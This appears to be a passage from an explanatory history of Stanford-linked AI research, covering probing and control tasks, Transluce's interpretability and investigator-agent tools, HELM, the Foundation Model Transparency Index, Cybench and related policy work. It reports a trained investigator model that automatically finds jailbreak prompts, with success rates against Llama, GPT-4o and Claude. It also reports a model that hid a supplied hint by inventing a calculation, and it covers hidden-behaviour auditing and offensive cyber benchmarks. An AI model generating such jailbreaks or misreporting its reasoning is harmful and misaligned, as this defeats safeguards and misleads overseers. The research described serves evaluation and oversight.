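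Koh and Liang showed machine-learning researchers that influence functions could work on neural networks and what they were good for. They did not invent influence functions, and extending them to large language models required a different approximation from theirs. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), one of the later papers to use their work directly, applied influence functions to language tasks and referred readers to Koh and Liang for the proofs.

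Researchers are still finding new uses for influence estimates. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies them to activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by shifting its internal activations while it runs. The estimates set each example's weight in computing the direction of the shift. *Steering by Influence* also follows the 2022 reply in treating its scores as estimates of the milder experiment's result rather than predictions about retraining.

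### What a probe has learned by itself

Influence functions do not show what a model has stored internally. To find out, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations and predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe's success does not establish that the model represents that property, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself from almost any activations that distinguish one word from another.

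Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is just memorizing labels. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be category 7. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real task without being good at memorizing.

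Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The two tasks were to identify each word's part of speech and to find the word it depends on grammatically.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
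| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the deeper probe was a tenth of a point more accurate but more than 21 points less selective. Researchers commonly tried to restrain such probes with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout did not reliably make them more selective, but shrinking the hidden layer did. The case for simple probes is weaker on grammatical links, where deeper probes remained more accurate even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them for selectivity. The model may encode some information about sentence structure in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

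Selectivity can also change conclusions about which of a model's layers better represents parts of speech. A linear probe identified them slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer may simply make it easier to recognize the word, from which the probe can often guess the part of speech.

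Control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, have their own weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with prompts. Its method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method compared, but other evidence in the paper pointed the other way. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels reflects the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) builds on Hewitt and Liang's code but measures how compactly the labels can be described given the activations. This measure reflects the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy, and it doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

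Researchers nevertheless still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a model really encodes a property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to models that write out their reasoning. Its probes predict whether an internal state taken from that reasoning will let the model answer correctly without writing the reasoning out. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing how early a state occurs. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main results scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where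 chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) also uses such controls. Its control probes stayed at chance, while most of the real probes were almost perfect. These examples show that the method is in current use, but not how many safety researchers use it. Even a highly selective probe can detect information that the model never uses.

Hewitt was already working on probes without Liang. Earlier in 2019, he and Manning had published one for detecting the grammatical structure of whole sentences. Hewitt's 2024 thesis went beyond examining existing models to designing ones that are easier to understand. The control-task paper does not seem to have depended on the safety grants, since Hewitt and Liang credit PECASE, a US government award for early-career scientists, for its funding.

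### Training AI systems to explain other AI systems

To use influence functions or probes, a researcher must already have a question about a particular prediction or property. In October 2024, Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, to automate more of this work. They argued in their launch letter that people cannot inspect such large systems by hand, and that AI companies should not be the main judges of their own products' safety because they have a commercial interest in the result. The founders planned to train AI systems to do the inspecting and to release the tools openly.

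*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, which has two parts. An encoder reduces the studied model's activations to a short list of active "concepts", 16 for each token (a word or piece of a word) from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, itself a language model, then answers a plain-English question about the studied model using only this list. Since the encoder doesn't receive the question, the concepts it picks have to be useful for many different questions.

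Most of the training needs no human labels. The encoder turns the model's activations on the middle of a web passage into concepts, which the decoder uses to predict how the passage continues. Huang and colleagues then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model had assumed about its user.

In one test, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the answer, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the hint. Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing something it should refuse. For one type of jailbreak, the decoder recognized the harmful request in 50% of cases, while the other methods stayed below 30%. For another type, limiting the decoder to a short list of concepts lost so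 much information that removing the limit more than tripled its score.

The list is meant to let people check the decoder's answers. The model's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts. This is weak support for the decoder's answers, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence is better for its answers about a well-known mistake, the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Those answers often mentioned dates, date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons.

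Huang and colleagues also found that the concepts became little clearer after about 100 million tokens of training. Sparse autoencoders, an established tool for breaking activations into features, did better on some measures when given enough data, and may still be the best choice for someone who wants only the dictionary of concepts.

Huang and colleagues credit this tool's idea of forcing information through a narrow set of concepts to a 2020 paper by Koh, Liang and others on "concept bottleneck models". Such a model first predicts concepts that people have chosen, then bases its final answer on those alone. The original version needed hand-made concepts and labels, whereas the Transluce tool learns its own concepts and uses them to explain a separate model.

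Liang worked with Transluce more directly on *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), by Li, Chowdhury and colleagues including Hashimoto, Schwettmann and Steinhardt. The team trained one language model, the investigator, to find prompts that make another model behave in a specified way. Finding a prompt that produces a given response is harder than seeing what response a prompt produces, so they collected many prompts with their responses and trained the investigator to work backward from response to prompt. They then rewarded prompts that made the desired response more likely. The investigator tended to rely on a single strategy, such as asking the other model to repeat a phrase, so in further rounds of training they penalized strategies it had already found.

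Counting the best of 25 attempts, the investigator succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B, the model it had trained against. An earlier method had also reached 100%. The same prompts worked on at most 28% of requests with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time. Some of that success may have come from jailbreaks written by people, because the investigator had learned from real conversations that may have included them. When trained on synthetic conversations instead, it still succeeded on every request against Llama, but on at most 8% with GPT-4o and none with Claude.

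The investigator also got the small Llama model to support 85% of a set of common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry, often by asking about a related subject without stating the false claim. The first stage of training alone had reached 82%, so the later stages added little on this task.

Others now use AI investigators too. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for uncovering hidden behaviors in models, gives a general-purpose Claude model investigative tools instead of training a specialist model. The similar name is not evidence that it borrowed from Li and colleagues.

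Transluce says its tools have also reached companies and governments. Its donation appeal, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, lists Liang as an adviser and reports that more than 25 organizations have used Docent, its tool for analyzing records of what AI agents do, including Anthropic in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before release. Transluce also describes itself as a contractor to the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI. It lists this as part of its work on independent evaluation but does not say what the contract covers.

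## Measuring models and the openness of their developers

Liang changed his research focus after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. He told Imbue that he had studied robustness because he suspected that deep learning did well on benchmarks but failed in real use. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could do far more than he had imagined. He decided that finding more ways to break such systems was "not where the action is", and he wanted instead to understand them, use them and study their effects on society.

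In a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast, Liang called himself a skeptic, partly because his adversarial tests had shown how badly earlier systems were broken. Models such as BERT had raised benchmark scores, but they would not have led him to start a research center. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

In the same interview, he said his years of work on adversarial examples had left him "very pessimistic" about fully robust guarantees for large models. Training a model to behave safely also seemed reactive to him, because developers correct one bad behavior, another appears, and nobody knows how many corrections would be enough.

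If nobody can guarantee how a model will behave, users at least need an accurate description of it. In *Percy Liang on CRFM's first and next 30 years*, podcast host Potts quotes Liang asking what the "contract" is when someone buys access to a model, and calling for "a nutrition label or a spec sheet". Steinhardt had used the same comparison to explain his move into robustness. In his new work on measurement, Liang therefore kept much of the old concern but gave up on proofs.

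### A name for the new models

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grew out of an attempt to copy GPT-3. Bommasani told the story in another Stanford podcast episode (2022). Christopher Ré, a Stanford computer scientist, proposed the copy in the winter of 2020–21, and Liang joined him. The team began with the older GPT-2 as a warm-up, which took six or seven months. Training kept collapsing on a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. Other developers knew about the problem and had unpublished fixes. The Stanford team found one cause by comparing its code with the public code of EleutherAI, an open research group. Bommasani concluded that open training code saves newcomers from rediscovering every trick.

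Meanwhile, researchers from many departments had become interested in these models. Liang suggested that each group write one page about what the models meant for its field, but every group wrote more. Bommasani organized the contributions, held them to a common standard and drew out the links between them. The result, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), has 26 sections and about 200 pages.

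The contributors wanted a new term because "language model" was too narrow for systems that also produce images or code. They chose "foundation" to convey that the models are central to many applications but incomplete on their own. They warned that every application built on a model inherits the model's defects.

The main objection was that "foundation" made the models sound more solid than they were. Jitendra Malik, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said at the center's 2021 workshop that the models were castles in the air. The center replied that it meant the word as in the foundation of a house, which can be badly built and is useless until someone builds on it. This answers the charge of overpraise, since much of the report is about harms, but readers who see only the term may still take it as a compliment.

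Some other critics thought the report treated the models as inevitable, and others thought Stanford was too close to the companies that build them. Bommasani replied to the first group that the models already existed and only their future course was undecided. He partly accepted the second criticism and said the report could have been clearer about funding.

### HELM: the same test for every model

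By 2022 developers were testing their models on such different tasks that comparison was often impossible. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced a common evaluation, HELM, to address this. They chose 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarizing news, and found that developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of them. Some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0% across 30 models.

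Each HELM test has three parts. The scenario sets what the model should do. The adaptation is the method of getting the model to do it, which in HELM meant giving every model the same instructions and the same few worked examples. The metrics then measure the result in seven ways:

- Accuracy is how often the model is right.
- Calibration is whether its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
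- Robustness here concerns small changes to the input, such as typing errors.
- Fairness is whether it does as well when the dialect or the people mentioned change.
- Bias is how far its text favors some groups or repeats stereotypes about them.
- Toxicity is how often it produces abusive text.
- Efficiency is how much time and computation it needs.

Two of these metrics, calibration and robustness, continue Liang's earlier work. Calibration measures how well a system can detect its own errors, the subject of his 2015 grant. HELM's robustness score takes the model's worst result over several versions of each question, which applies the minimax idea on a small scale.

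Liang and colleagues also published every prompt and output, so anyone can check whether a low score reflects a bad answer or a scoring error. They found that small changes in a prompt's format could change a model's score considerably, so testing every model with the same format will still favor some over others.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which Liang and Bommasani co-authored, applied the same approach to harmful behavior. It combined five existing benchmarks, covering six kinds of risk such as fraud and harassment, and tested 24 models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had funded Liang in 2015, used scores from the October 2025 release of the HELM Safety leaderboard as one indicator in rating AI companies.

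| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, accounts for nearly all the difference between the companies' scores. One of the other four tests, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of 100 blunt requests about matters such as self-harm and violence. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* covers 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between them. A model can therefore do poorly on HarmBench, the one hard test, and still have a reassuring overall score of 0.91.

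HELM is now mostly a record of past models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since June 1, 2026, and will add no new features or leaderboard results. The code and old results remain available. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists offshoots for medicine, images and audio, among other uses.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

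HELM could test a model through its public interface, but only the developer knows what data the model was trained on and who uses it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which Bommasani and Liang produced with researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores developers on how much of this information they disclose.

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They cover the resources that go into a model (such as data, labor and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release. A company earns a point for disclosing information, whether or not the practice it discloses is good. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any disagreement, and the company can then contest the result. In 2025 the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions.

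| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Researchers' search of public material | Reports from the developers | Reports from 7 companies; researchers' search for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from new disclosures. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that developers revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The eight developers scored in both years gained 19 points on average, so the addition of more open companies does not fully explain the rise. But the method had also changed, since companies now had to address every indicator directly and researchers no longer risked missing a document.

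The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 is harder to interpret, because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the test stricter in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Previously, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". Now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so the drop cannot show how much less companies disclosed.

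Stanford's institute for human-centered AI nevertheless announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated the claim. Other findings support it better than the averages do. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM reported that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The Israeli company AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, although it still came third overall.

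Comparisons within a single year avoid most of the problem, because every company is scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. IBM led the 2025 edition, the latest, with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. One of the more worrying results for safety is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

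### EleutherAI's objections

Days after the first edition appeared, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues published a long criticism on EleutherAI's blog, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). Their main complaint was that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. By their count, access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) and its training data was worth only 3 points out of 100, although outsiders need these to check a developer's claims. GPT-4 scored 48 even though its developer had revealed almost nothing about how it was built.

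The critics used BLOOM-Z, an openly released research model, as their main example. It lost points for having no policies on user data, which its developers never collected, and for not disclosing information that was in its linked paper. The critics thought it deserved 85%. They acknowledged that some of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. This gave them a stake in the score, but overlooking the paper would be an error regardless.

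The index's team replied that they had deliberately defined transparency broadly to include what happens after release, and that open developers scored much better on how models are built. They also told EleutherAI that publishing weights helps a developer earn points on six indicators. The critics had the better argument on this point, since they checked and found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six even though OpenAI had not published its weights.

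Later editions removed some grounds for complaint. The 2025 index covers only companies, since other developers work differently. A company that does not know its energy use can now get credit for naming the cloud provider that does. But open weights still earn only one point.

Lambert and colleagues also predicted that companies would win by hiring people to write documents, which would favor the largest firms. The findings of Wan and colleagues partly support this. Companies scored considerably higher when they wrote their own reports and engaged with the researchers, and contesting the first scores raised the average by almost 10 points. But the largest firms did not come out on top, and Writer and AI21 Labs, both much smaller than Google or Meta, came second and third.

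### Testing for dangerous abilities

The Stanford group has also measured what models could do for an attacker. Cybench, which Andy Zhang, Liang and others released in 2024, contains 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" contests, in which security specialists find and exploit a planted weakness to recover a hidden piece of text. An AI agent gets the files and a computer on which it can run commands, read the results and try again. The contests recorded how long the first human team took to solve each task, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, which gives a measure of difficulty.

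In the first Cybench tests, the best agents solved only tasks that human teams had solved in 11 minutes or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of all the tasks. Zhang and colleagues also split tasks into smaller steps to see how far an agent got before failing. The American and British government AI safety institutes used Cybench to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and Anthropic adopted it for its own safety reports.

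Models then improved so quickly that Cybench stopped being useful for comparing the best of them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task it was given when allowed 30 attempts at each. This result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended network, because contest tasks are self-contained and always have a solution. But a developer can no longer cite a low Cybench score as evidence that its best model is harmless.

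Open Philanthropy granted Stanford $2,937,000 for a benchmark, led by Liang, of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities. That is slightly more than its 2017 and 2021 grants to him combined. Unlike those open-ended grants, this one came from a call for benchmarks of agents on consequential real-world tasks. The grant notice does not name Cybench, but the description fits it.

### Steinhardt's route to measurement

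Steinhardt began working on benchmarks separately, after leaving Stanford for Berkeley. There he and Dawn Song advised Dan Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In 2020 the three of them and four colleagues released MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall but near chance on some questions about law and morality.

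MMLU became one of the most widely used tests of language models, and HELM included it as a core scenario. HELM Safety also includes HarmBench, another benchmark that Hendrycks helped create.

Steinhardt also used benchmarks to test how well people could predict progress in AI. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the best scores that models would reach by June 2022. For MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. For MATH, a set of competition problems from Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others, they expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. The forecasters underestimated progress on both benchmarks, though two benchmarks over one year are a small sample.

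In 2025 Steinhardt and Liang co-authored *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* with Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues. An agent benchmark can fail because its tasks can be completed without the ability it is meant to test, or because its scoring accepts wrong results. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of one well-known benchmark, because some requests were impossible to fulfill and doing nothing counted as success. They wrote a checklist for benchmark designers, and applying it to a cybersecurity benchmark reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

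The paper shows that Steinhardt and Liang both now worry about a test's validity as well as a model's score. It isn't evidence of a renewed partnership between them, because the paper had a large team from many institutions, including Schwettmann of Transluce and Kapoor of the transparency index.

### Bommasani in policy

Bommasani applied the work on disclosure to government policy. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, lists Bommasani first among its authors, who also include Liang. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators and set up a system for reporting harmful incidents.

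Three months later Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The governor's office presented the law as a response to the report. Over the same months the researchers were preparing the 2025 transparency index, which has new indicators on whistleblowers, incident reporting and legal protection for outside evaluators.

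The European Commission named Bommasani a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's transparency chapter includes a standard form for recording facts about a model, such as its training data and energy use. Much of this information goes to regulators or to businesses that build on the model, so a company can follow the code and still score badly on the index, which counts only what the public can see.

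Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the code scored slightly higher than those that did not. This is weak evidence that the code changed their behavior, because companies already willing to disclose more may have been more likely to sign. Wan and colleagues also state that the AI Act's transparency requirements incorporated the 2023 index, but this is the index team's account of its own influence.

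In November 2026 Bommasani set out a wider position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", written with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have also worked on the transparency index. The three look for a path between preparing for a superintelligence that remakes society and defending things as they are. They expect AI's abilities to improve rapidly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence.

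Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks may overstate AI's usefulness, since most of them require checkable answers. They call for institutional reform and consider society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected defense against AI's risks.
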